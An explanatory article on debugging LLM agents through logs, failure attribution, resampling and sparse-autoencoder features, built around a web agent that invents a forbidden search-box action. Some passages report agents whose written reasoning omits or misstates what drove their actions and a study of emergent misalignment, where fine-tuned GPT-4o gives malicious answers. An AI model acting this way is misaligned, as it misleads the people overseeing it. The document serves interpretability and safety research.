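# Debugging LLM agents by inspecting their internal features

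## What does it mean to debug an agent from its features?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop: the model reads an observation (such as a web page or the output of a command), chooses an action such as a tool call, sees the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or something stops it. When an agent does something odd, its developers usually start from the log, the recorded text and events of the run. To debug from features, an investigator examines the numbers the model computed on its way to the faulty step and looks for a recognisable internal state that accounts for the fault. The techniques come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares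 this to decompiling a program back into readable code.

### The loop, and a search box that isn't there

A language model on its own only produces text. The rest of an agent is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and stores its history. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of the agent's loop. The harness turns a raw signal from the environment, such as a website or code repository, into an observation the model can use. It then assembles a context from the goal, the earlier observations and anything it has kept in memory. The model uses this context to propose an action. The harness checks the proposal, executes the action if it passes, and updates its memory with the result.

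It helps to distinguish the action the model proposes from the one the harness executes, because the harness can block, garble or fail to parse a proposal. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the input the harness gives it on each turn, so an agent that seems to have forgotten something may not have been given it again.

One example will do for most of what follows. It comes from a study of web agents by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, and for now only the symptom matters. The task is to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, a car dealer. At each step the harness gives the model the task, up to three of its earlier steps, a simplified version of the page and a list of the actions that the page allows. An instruction in capitals forbids anything off the list. The model replies with a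 one-sentence thought and one action, and here the action is to type into a search box. The list contains no search box. (Clicking the "Shop" link in the header would have opened the inventory.)

### Whose fault is it?

Different faults could produce that line of output. The page may have had a search box that was dropped by the code that builds the action list, in which case the harness is at fault and the model read the page correctly. Or an earlier click may have failed while the tool reported success, giving the model a false account of where it was. The prompt could also be to blame. The one in this study shows sample selectors that plainly belong to other sites (one mentions the Super Bowl) before it forbids anything off the list, which could cause confusion. Finally, the model may write an action that doesn't exist even though the list is complete, the tools work, and the prompt is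 clear. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction, reserving "reasoning failures" for errors that arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct.

Features can directly explain a failure only if the fault is in the model. If the harness left the search box out of the model's input, a perfect reading of the activations would show the model responding sensibly to the input it received.

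Surveys of real agent software suggest caution about blaming the model when an agent fails. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 385 faults from 40 code repositories. Its category counts, which add up to 370, put 155 faults in infrastructure and reliability, 86 in reasoning and control, 67 in context and memory, and 62 in tools and integration. Even the "reasoning and control" faults are largely software bugs, such as misconfigured model endpoints, wrong token counts and broken stopping rules. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and found that about 45% concerned the harness. Typical flaws were stale or missing context, ambiguous tool descriptions and retry loops. Neither count gives a base rate for agents in use, because both come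 from issue trackers and code changes, and a developer who can't retrain the model has little reason to file its bad judgement as a bug.

Zhang and colleagues held the model fixed and swapped the harness. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long-context planning tasks, the model MiniMax M3 scored 87.0 out of 100 inside the harness Codex CLI and 12.7 inside Pi CLI. They also looked for turns in which a model wrote that it intended to act and then produced neither an action nor any visible text. With the model Kimi K2.7 on another benchmark, this happened in 40.5% of attempts under Pi CLI and in none under the harness OpenCode. It is hard to say whether the model or the harness is at fault, because the model produced the empty turns but did so under only one of the two harnesses.

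The visible symptom may appear several steps after the mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes how a single faulty step can cascade through a run, so an investigator has to find the right step before inspecting the model's internals.

### What there is to look at inside the model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, often called the MLP. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) says the MLP does more of the abstract processing.

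Crucially, a layer adds to the activation and leaves what was there in place. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ stands for whatever that layer computes, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The last layer's activation is the starting list plus everything the layers added, and the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. Because it is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much each layer added.

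The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A prompt of 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent, would produce about 1.3 billion numbers for one step of one run. Inspection often starts at the last token of the prompt. Each position can't draw on later ones, so only the last has access to the entire input, and the model predicts the next token directly from that position.

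### Why not just read the neurons?

Neurons are the single units inside a layer, and attempts to work out what each one responds to mostly fail. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, a small older model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Many neurons respond to several things that have no evident connection.

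The leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, a hypothesis that has its doubters. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers, and that it packs in more of these directions than it has numbers. This works because most concepts are absent most of the time. A text about used cars rarely involves Arabic grammar, so the two can share neurons and rarely interfere with each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that they do this when the inputs are sparse enough, with some interference between concepts.

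If the linear representation hypothesis is roughly right, the useful unit to study is a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers call a direction a feature when they interpret it as standing for a concept. The practical problem is to find the features without a list of them.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features back up:

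$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

$$x' = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $f$ holds one number per feature, and there are many more features than there are numbers in $x$. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, $b_{dec}$ is a baseline that the SAE learns, and $b_{enc}$, when negative, works as a threshold that a feature must clear before it registers. Training makes the following loss as small as it can:

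$$L = \|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input and disentangle nothing. The SAE discards information if the penalty is too heavy.

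Suppose, for an example small enough to work by hand, that a model's activations have only two numbers and a dictionary has three features with made-up labels and these directions: "search" (1, 0), "menu" (−0.6, 0.8) and "price" (−0.6, −0.8). Three concepts in two dimensions is about the smallest possible case of superposition. The encoder uses the same three directions, with $b_{dec}$ = (1, 1), $b_{enc}$ = −0.2 for every feature and $\lambda$ = 0.1.

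Suppose the model computes $x$ = (3, 1.5).

- Subtracting the baseline leaves (2, 0.5).
- Multiplying this with each direction gives 2.0 for "search", −0.8 for "menu" and −1.6 for "price".
- After the threshold and the ReLU, $f$ = (1.8, 0, 0).
- The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.8, 1).

On this reading, the activation contains "search" at strength 1.8 and nothing else. This leaves $x - x'$ = (0.2, 0.5) unexplained. Its squared length is 0.29, compared with 4.25 for the whole activation measured from the baseline, so about 7% of the squared length is unexplained. Adding the penalty of 0.18 gives a loss of 0.47. The 0.2 is there because the threshold lowers the estimate. The 0.5 might be noise or a trace of a concept the dictionary lacks, and an investigator couldn't tell which from $f$.

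If the activation contains both "search" and "menu", each at a true strength of 2, they add up to (0.8, 1.6) above the baseline, and the same steps give $f$ = (0.6, 0.6, 0). The SAE picks out the right two features, but at less than a third of their true strength, and leaves 49% of the squared length unexplained, because the two directions point partly against each other and partly cancel. A trained encoder can do somewhat better than this crude one. A real model also has thousands of dimensions, with room for an enormous number of directions almost at right angles, which reduces the interference but never quite to zero.

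SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained in production-scale models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, few enough for a person to review. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If the cause of a failure lies in the remaining variance, which could be up to 35%, it won't appear in the list of active features.

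The features also have no labels at first. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to label a feature, which is to collect the passages on which it is active and ask another language model what they have in common. These labels are most reliable when the feature is strongly active. One feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "transit infrastructure" responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, but at weak strengths it also responded to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. Someone who relied on that label to interpret a weak activation in an agent's run could wrongly conclude that the agent was processing something about transport.

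### What debugging from features hopes to achieve

Researchers do a handful of things with activations and features once they have them, and the terms recur constantly:

- A **circuit** is a set of connected model components or features that together produce a behaviour.
- A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, for instance whether the coming action is on the list.
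- **Ablation** means removing a feature or component and seeing whether the output changes.
- **Steering** means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change what the model does.
- **Activation patching** means copying activations from one run into another to see which of them carry an effect.

Debugging from features aims to identify the internal state that led to a particular faulty output, so that the fix addresses that state. If the harness, tools and prompt are all in order in the search box example, the model might have learned in training to expect a search box on car sites, strongly enough to outweigh the list. Or it might have misread an entry on the list as a search box. Both would leave the same action in the log, but they need different fixes. Renaming the confusing entry would fix a misreading but do little about the expectation. For that, a developer might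 try an explicit note that the page has no search box, or further training.

A developer could, and probably should, have the harness reject any action that isn't on the list. That stops the bad action but doesn't get the agent to the car, because the model may well propose using the search box again on the next turn.

To be useful for debugging, a feature has to be active at the step in question, to have helped produce the output rather than just being active at the same time, and to be specific enough to suggest a change. A feature labeled "errors" that is active when the error occurs might meet the first two conditions and still leave the developer with nothing to do.

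## What can logs and written reasoning reveal, and where do they stop?

Many agent faults are ordinary software bugs that can be found without inspecting the model's internal features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a proposal on research strategy, recommends starting with the simplest methods and using more complex ones only when those fail. One simple method is to read the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), which is the text it produces before it answers or acts.

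The simple way to debug an agent is to work from its log. An investigator records every model call and tool call, finds the step where the run went wrong, and forms a hypothesis about the cause. To test the hypothesis, the investigator edits the relevant text, reruns the step many times, and compares how often the fault recurs with and without the edit.

### Recording what the model was given

A log that records only an agent's outputs can make it hard to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reviewed 184 failed runs whose public logs leave out the agents' inputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the faulty step. For their own benchmark, TraceElephant, they put a small program between the agent and the model to copy every request and response. The log records each step's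 complete input, the model's output and the raw tool record, along with the whole system's prompts, tools and code. Hiding the inputs and the system description from an automated investigator reduced the share of runs in which it identified the faulty step from 30% to 17%.

With a full record, a developer can check several explanations of the CarMax failure in minutes. They can compare the saved page with the prompt to see whether the harness left a search box out of the action list. They can also compare the model's raw reply with the command the harness tried to run. If the model chose the "Shop" link and a parser garbled it, the reply would be valid but the command would be wrong.

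If each prompt includes only the three previous steps, the prompt at step 6 no longer contains what the agent tried at step 2. An agent that repeats a click that failed at step 2 is then working from a truncated history, and changing the model won't fix that.

How many failures can be explained from logs alone depends heavily on the system. *MASLab* (2025) examined a multi-agent method running on Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small older model, because the method was an outlier. Replies in the wrong format made up 53% of its failures on one question set and 57% on another. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed tool-use runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. Sorting failures this way is harder without an error message, and *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed multi-agent runs often finish without one.

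### Finding the step that went wrong

If the software works correctly, the next task is to find the faulty step. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they usually look for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents have to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieves a correct table. The decisive error comes at step 16, when another agent overlooks *Demon Slayer* in that table. At step 19, the system answers five instead of six.

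Definitions differ, though, and can blame different steps for the same failure. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. A developer who wants to stop the first agent from making up facts would pick the earlier step.

People don't agree well on which steps caused a failure either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experienced AI engineers independently review 289 failed runs and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Each engineer took about 31 minutes on each of the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three engineers marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement is about strategy, since one engineer may expect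 an agent to search the web first while another accepts starting with code. Some of it probably comes from differences in strictness, because the engineers could mark as many steps as they liked. Annotators for TraceElephant had to choose a single step, and they agreed better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The usual test for language models is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark built from the same 184 failed runs that Chen and colleagues reviewed. Each run has one labelled step. Step accuracy counts predictions that name exactly that step, and agent accuracy counts those that name any step by the same agent. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to recent commercial models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On the shorter runs, which average 9 steps, Claude Opus 5 found the exact step 50.8%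 of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 52.4%. On the longer runs, which average 29 steps, both scored 35.7% and the older Opus 4.8 scored 39.3%. Every score on the longer runs is a multiple of 1/28, so the gap between 35.7% and 39.3% is probably a single run.

Newer benchmarks avoid the labelling problem by causing failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects an error at a chosen step, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the outcome changes from success to failure, so the decisive step is known to be the one where the error was injected. This produced 12,326 failed runs. A third benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) scored the two kinds of error separately.

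| Runs | Origin of the failures | Exact step found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, 220 | agents' own mistakes | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Who&When, 184 | agents' own mistakes | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| AFTraj test set, 55 | agents' own mistakes | 54.5% | Xu and Gao |
| AFTraj test set, 108 | injected errors | 63.9% | Xu and Gao |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | injected errors | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |

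The rows come from different models and methods, so only large gaps mean much. Still, injected errors look easier to find, and Xu and Gao partly explain why. They trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scores the reasoning at each step in isolation, so it can't check a claim against what happened earlier. It still found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another, so the injected steps evidently read differently from the rest. GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found 58.8% of the errors on the first agent. On AFTraj, the same kind of classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro as nearly saturated, which is therefore weak evidence about the failures a developer will meet.

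Deng and colleagues got 52.7% on Who&When by having a model (GLM-5.2) map which steps used which earlier results, then trace suspicious steps backwards and forwards along those links. The same model scored only 17.9% when it read the log in one go. But if an answer within three steps of the label counts as correct, the scores are 71.7% with tracing and 68.5% without. A developer who is going to read the surrounding steps anyway therefore gains little from tracing. Someone who wants to inspect activations gains more, because each activation belongs to a particular token of a particular step.

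Long software logs may be even harder. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) annotated the errors in 148 large agent traces, and the best model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. That model is now several generations old, so its score is better evidence of how difficult the traces are than of what current models can do.

Finding the step can also include naming the kind of error. The best-known scheme for this is MAST (Cemri et al., 2025). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result. Counting errors by type at least suggests where to start. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and put disobeying the task specification at 11.8% and incorrect verification at 9.1%.

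Even rough diagnoses can be useful. When Deng and colleagues gave theirs to a system that writes reusable lessons for an agent, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's normal procedure.

### Editing the context and resampling

Labelling a step in a finished log can't show that the step caused the failure. For example, the original MAST study found that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should go back to the moment before the fault, change only that thing, and let the agent continue.

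A single rerun is not enough, because a model normally draws each token at random, weighted by its scores. The same prompt can lead to an invented search box on one attempt and the "Shop" link on the next. Resampling gives a rate to compare instead. It means restarting a run from a chosen point many times and counting how often the behaviour recurs.

Suppose the CarMax page, parser and history are all in order, and suspicion falls on the sample selectors from other sites that the prompt contains. The investigator saves the prompt and makes a copy that differs only in lacking those samples. In this made-up example, the model invents a search box in 6 of 10 replies to the original and in 3 of 10 replies to the copy. Halving the rate looks like a result. With $n$ replies to each version and rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

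$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

which here is $\sqrt{(0.24 + 0.21)/10} \approx 0.21$. A 95% interval runs about two standard errors either way, so the true reduction could be anything from 72 percentage points to minus 12, and a negative reduction would mean that the edit made things worse. With 50 replies to each version and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 11 and 49 points.

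To plan the number of replies in advance, the investigator can turn the formula round:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the edit has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 60% from 30% takes about 40 replies to each version, telling 60% from 50% takes about 385, and telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. Studying rare misbehaviour this way, often the kind people care most about, therefore requires many replies.

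An investigator who tests ten useless edits at the 5% significance level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive, so it is worth retesting a promising edit on fresh replies.

Some effects are so large that the arithmetic is unimportant. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Replacing most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

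To replay only the agent's next action, an investigator needs just the saved prompt and access to the same model with the same settings. To replay more of the run, the investigator must also restore the website, files or database, and it is easy to make subtle mistakes in doing so. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of the model. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the state of the random number generator that decided which calls would fail. Once the snapshots included it, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the error, nor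 would checking the final result, which was the same every time.

An edit can also put the agent in a situation that could never arise. If an agent deleted a file and the investigator removes the deletion from its history, the file is still missing from the disk, and the edit causes the agent's later confusion.

Aghzal and colleagues ran into a related difficulty with their web agent. They took steps at which the model had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list, and reran the step. The model invented an action in 38% of cases, so a missing option often produces the fault, but not reliably. By the next step, the original and edited runs were often on different pages, and they made the same choice only 28% of the time. It therefore makes sense to compare the action right after the edit or the final outcome, but not much in between.

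An edit that doesn't change the model's choice is also hard to interpret. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the action list, the model often kept its choice if it had used the same element in an earlier step, because it could copy the element from its history. Anyone who edited only the list would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter.

### A located step is still unexplained

Resampling can reveal a surprising amount about a black box. In the CarMax case, resampling with a suspect entry renamed would help to show whether the model misread the list or acted on a learned expectation. But an investigator can learn only which text in the input matters, not what the model does with it. If deleting the whole action list changes the rate and no smaller edit does, the cause could be the list's length, its format, the absence of anything resembling a search, or some combination that nobody has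 thought to try. Testing each guess takes a separate edit and a few hundred more replies.

Activation patching applies the same logic as resampling, but swaps activations instead of text. It can also vary something that has no counterpart in the prompt, such as that learned expectation.

### How far to trust the model's own account

The log includes the agent's written reasoning, which looks like an explanation and is very useful for finding faulty steps. When Xu and Gao removed it from the logs of an agent that plays text games, three models' accuracy at finding the error fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. In one of these logs, the agent declares a book ready to put away although, according to an earlier step, the book wasn't there. However, the errors were injected by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and reasoning written under such an instruction may reveal the mistake more plainly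 than usual.

The same text is less trustworthy as an explanation of the action. The model generates it like any other output, and nothing guarantees that it mentions what influenced the choice. Sometimes the problem is obvious because the agent writes that it will do one thing and does another. MAST has a category for these cases, which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as an inconsistency between reasoning and behaviour. A plausible reason that had no influence on the choice is harder to catch because the log looks coherent.

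Resampling can show whether a model's written thoughts leave out a cause of its behaviour. Suppose removing the sample selectors from the CarMax prompt cuts the invention rate from 60% to 30% over a few hundred replies, and none of the model's thoughts mention the samples. Then the samples are a cause that the thoughts omit, however sensible the thoughts sound. We can test a stated reason the same way, by removing whatever it refers to and seeing whether the behaviour continues. The CarMax agent writes only one sentence of thought, so it is bound to leave something out.

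Some evidence suggests that an agent's decision can be partly settled before its reasoning starts. Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one step that would end in an invented action and one that would end in a valid action, the probe ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. The reasoning written after that point might have no influence on the action. It might also matter a good deal, since the probe misranked about one pair in five and could be detecting only that some pages are harder than others.

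A model's answers can also leave out information that its activations contain. Zheng and colleagues tested this in small open models reading logs of other agents' failed runs. With Qwen 7B, a probe picked the step labelled as faulty in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers picked it in 14.3% at best. Some of the gap arises because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. That may not explain all of it, because the model's answers improved to 30.2% when the researchers strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that wrote the answer. However, choosing those parts also required labelled runs. Neither this experiment nor the web-agent study measures how often an agent's written reasoning misstates the cause of its own action.

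Asking an agent to review its own reasoning afterwards is probably a weak way to find errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, that placed identical wrong claims either in a model's own earlier thoughts or in text attributed to a user, a tool or a memory store. The models explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared to come from elsewhere. An investigator who wants a model to assess a suspicious thought would do better to present it as coming from another source.

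## How are the features behind a faulty output found?

Once an investigator has used the log to trace a failure to one step, they can run that step again and record the activations if they have the model's weights. They then choose which layers and tokens to examine, convert the activations there into SAE features, rank the features, read what the top few respond to, and form a hypothesis about the fault. Ranking is the hardest part because hundreds of features may be active on a single token, the prompt has thousands of tokens, and nearly all of the active features are unrelated to the fault.

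### Replaying the exact tokens

The replay has to use the same tokens as the original run, and the text in the log doesn't guarantee that. The serving software uses a chat template to turn the conversation into one string, with markers between the turns, and then splits the string into tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* warns that turning tokens into text and encoding the text again can give different tokens. This can easily happen with tool calls. LMSYS (2026) gives an example in which a rewritten tool call gains a space after every comma and colon. The call means the same thing, but the model receives different tokens and so computes different activations.

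Logging the token IDs, the integers that stand for the tokens, is safer. *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option in vLLM, a program for serving models, that returns the IDs of both the prompt and the reply. vLLM's developers intended it for reinforcement learning, where the same mismatch disturbs training. If the log also records the probability of each token the agent wrote, the investigator can first check that the replay reproduces those probabilities.

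### Choosing layers and positions

Most investigators start with layers around the middle of the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow dataset) and sorted the features that had changed. Features with a recognisable meaning, such as sarcasm or manipulation, were clearest in the middle layers. Early layers mostly had features for the structure of the prompt, and late layers had features for the structure of the output.

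Public SAEs cover only some layers of some models, so availability also affects which layer is studied. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) studied layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because that layer had a public SAE, although the relevant probe accuracy peaks at layer 21.

The search for these features naturally starts at the last token of the prompt, but it also has to cover earlier tokens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) estimated how removing individual features would change a model's answer. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect that a predictor using only the last token could not detect. Almost all of these features were never active on that token. They act earlier in the prompt, and attention carries their influence forward in later layers.

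Looking at every token brings back the problem of too many features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, compares three ways to narrow the search: ranking features by how much they change at a recurring event, by their average activation in a window around the event, or by their average over the whole task. For the CarMax agent, the event could be when it starts to write its action. Averages over a whole turn take little storage, but they dilute brief activity. A feature that activates at strength 10 on only three tokens of a 3,000-token prompt averages 0.01.

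### Encoding the activations

The SAE then converts each chosen activation into a list of features. Tiwari and colleagues first checked how well their SAE reconstructed the activations, and found a normalised squared error of 0.21. Anyone debugging an agent should probably repeat this check on the failing step. The SAE that OpenAI used in the work described below was trained on 1,024-token stretches of ordinary pre-training documents. An agent's prompt is often much longer and full of page markup and JSON, so the error may be higher than a published average.

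### Ranking by activation

The simplest method ranks features by their strength on the failing step. This is fine for a first look, but the top features tend to describe the situation. On the CarMax page, we would expect features for web markup, cars and numbered lists, which would be just as strong on a step that went well.

A better ranking compares failed steps with successful ones. The investigator averages each feature over both groups and takes the difference. Because some features have much larger activations than others, it helps to divide by the spread, which gives Cohen's $d$:

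$$d_i = \frac{\bar f_i^{\,\text{failed}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{successful}}}{s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the pooled within-group standard deviation of feature $i$. Suppose one feature averages 6.0 on failed steps and 5.0 on successful ones, with $s$ = 4, and another averages 0.6 and 0.1, with $s$ = 0.25. The first has the larger raw difference, but its $d$ is only 0.25. The second has a $d$ of 2.0, so it separates the groups well.

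With this many features, some will separate the groups by luck. If an SAE has 16,384 features and none of them is related to the failure, testing each at the 5% level produces about 819 false positives. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and keeps the first $k$ features. On average, no more than about 5% of the features it keeps should be false positives. For the procedure to keep 100 of 16,384 features, the hundredth-smallest p-value must be at most about 0.0003.

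In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automated this kind of search. They compared ranks instead of averages because SAE activations are mostly zero with a few large values. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and discarded features with small effects. A language model screened the remaining features and kept only 0.2% to 4.0% of them.

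Their groups differed mainly in one way, such as Spanish prompts against prompts in other languages, whereas failed and successful agent steps differ in many ways at once. If an agent fails more often on long pages, a feature for long pages will rank high and pass the statistical tests, even if it didn't cause the failures. Steps from the same run also aren't independent observations, so treating them as independent will make the p-values too low.

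### Comparing a model before and after training

When a fault appears after further training, the investigator can compare the model before and after that training on the same prompts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as bad car maintenance advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

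Researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after training that made it misaligned, and recorded the activations of 2.1 million SAE features at the middle layer. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these at every token and graded the answers. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they searched more finely for the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They ended up with ten features. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering against it made the misaligned models behave better.

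Wang and colleagues numbered each feature by its rank in the first step, which sorted features by how much their activation increased. The ten features that best controlled misalignment ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. The increase in activation therefore worked as a rough filter, but someone who read only the top nine features would have missed all of them. Nobody tested the features below rank 1,000.

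Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was fairly easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, a model could grade it, and the extra training was short. A developer debugging an agent often has only one version of the model anyway.

### Attribution

A feature's activation measures how strongly the feature is present, and its attribution estimates how much it contributed to a particular output. Attribution is roughly the activation times the effect of the feature's direction on the output score.

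Suppose that, just before the CarMax agent types into the search box that isn't there, two features are active. A "car listings" feature has an activation of 8, and each unit of it raises the score of the faulty action by 0.05. A "search box" feature has an activation of only 2, but each unit raises the score by 1.0. The attributions are

$$8 \times 0.05 = 0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \times 1.0 = 2.0$$

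The "search box" feature is a quarter as active as "car listings" but contributes five times as much to the output, so a ranking by activation would have put it lower.

The effect per unit is a gradient, the slope of the output score with respect to the activation. A backward pass, the calculation used to adjust a model during training, computes the gradients for every token and layer at once. Measuring the effects directly would require rerunning the model once for each feature in the dictionary, with that feature removed.

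There is a small technical obstacle when the gradient is taken with respect to the SAE's features, because the model doesn't contain the SAE. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) handles it by adding the SAE's reconstruction to the activation and subtracting an identical copy that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two cancel, so the output doesn't change, but the gradient now passes through the features. The same work replaces the plain activation with the difference between two versions of a prompt:

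$$A_i = \sum_t \frac{\partial Y}{\partial f_{i,t}}\left(f_{i,t}^{\,\text{original}} - f_{i,t}^{\,\text{altered}}\right)$$

$Y$ is the output score and $t$ runs over the relevant tokens. This version suits an investigator who has already found a prompt edit that stops the fault, as long as the original and edited prompts line up token by token.

### OpenAI's attribution study

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who also worked on the persona study, replaced the two-model comparison with attribution. They give two reasons. The features that change most between two models don't necessarily cause the behaviour, so the filter could discard the important ones before anyone steers with them. The comparison also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

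Their method needs one model and a set of prompts to which it sometimes responds well and sometimes badly. For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the attribution is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at a middle layer, $\bar a$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is low when the model gives the completion a high probability. Because of the minus sign, $\delta$ is positive when a feature is above its average and raises the completion's probability.

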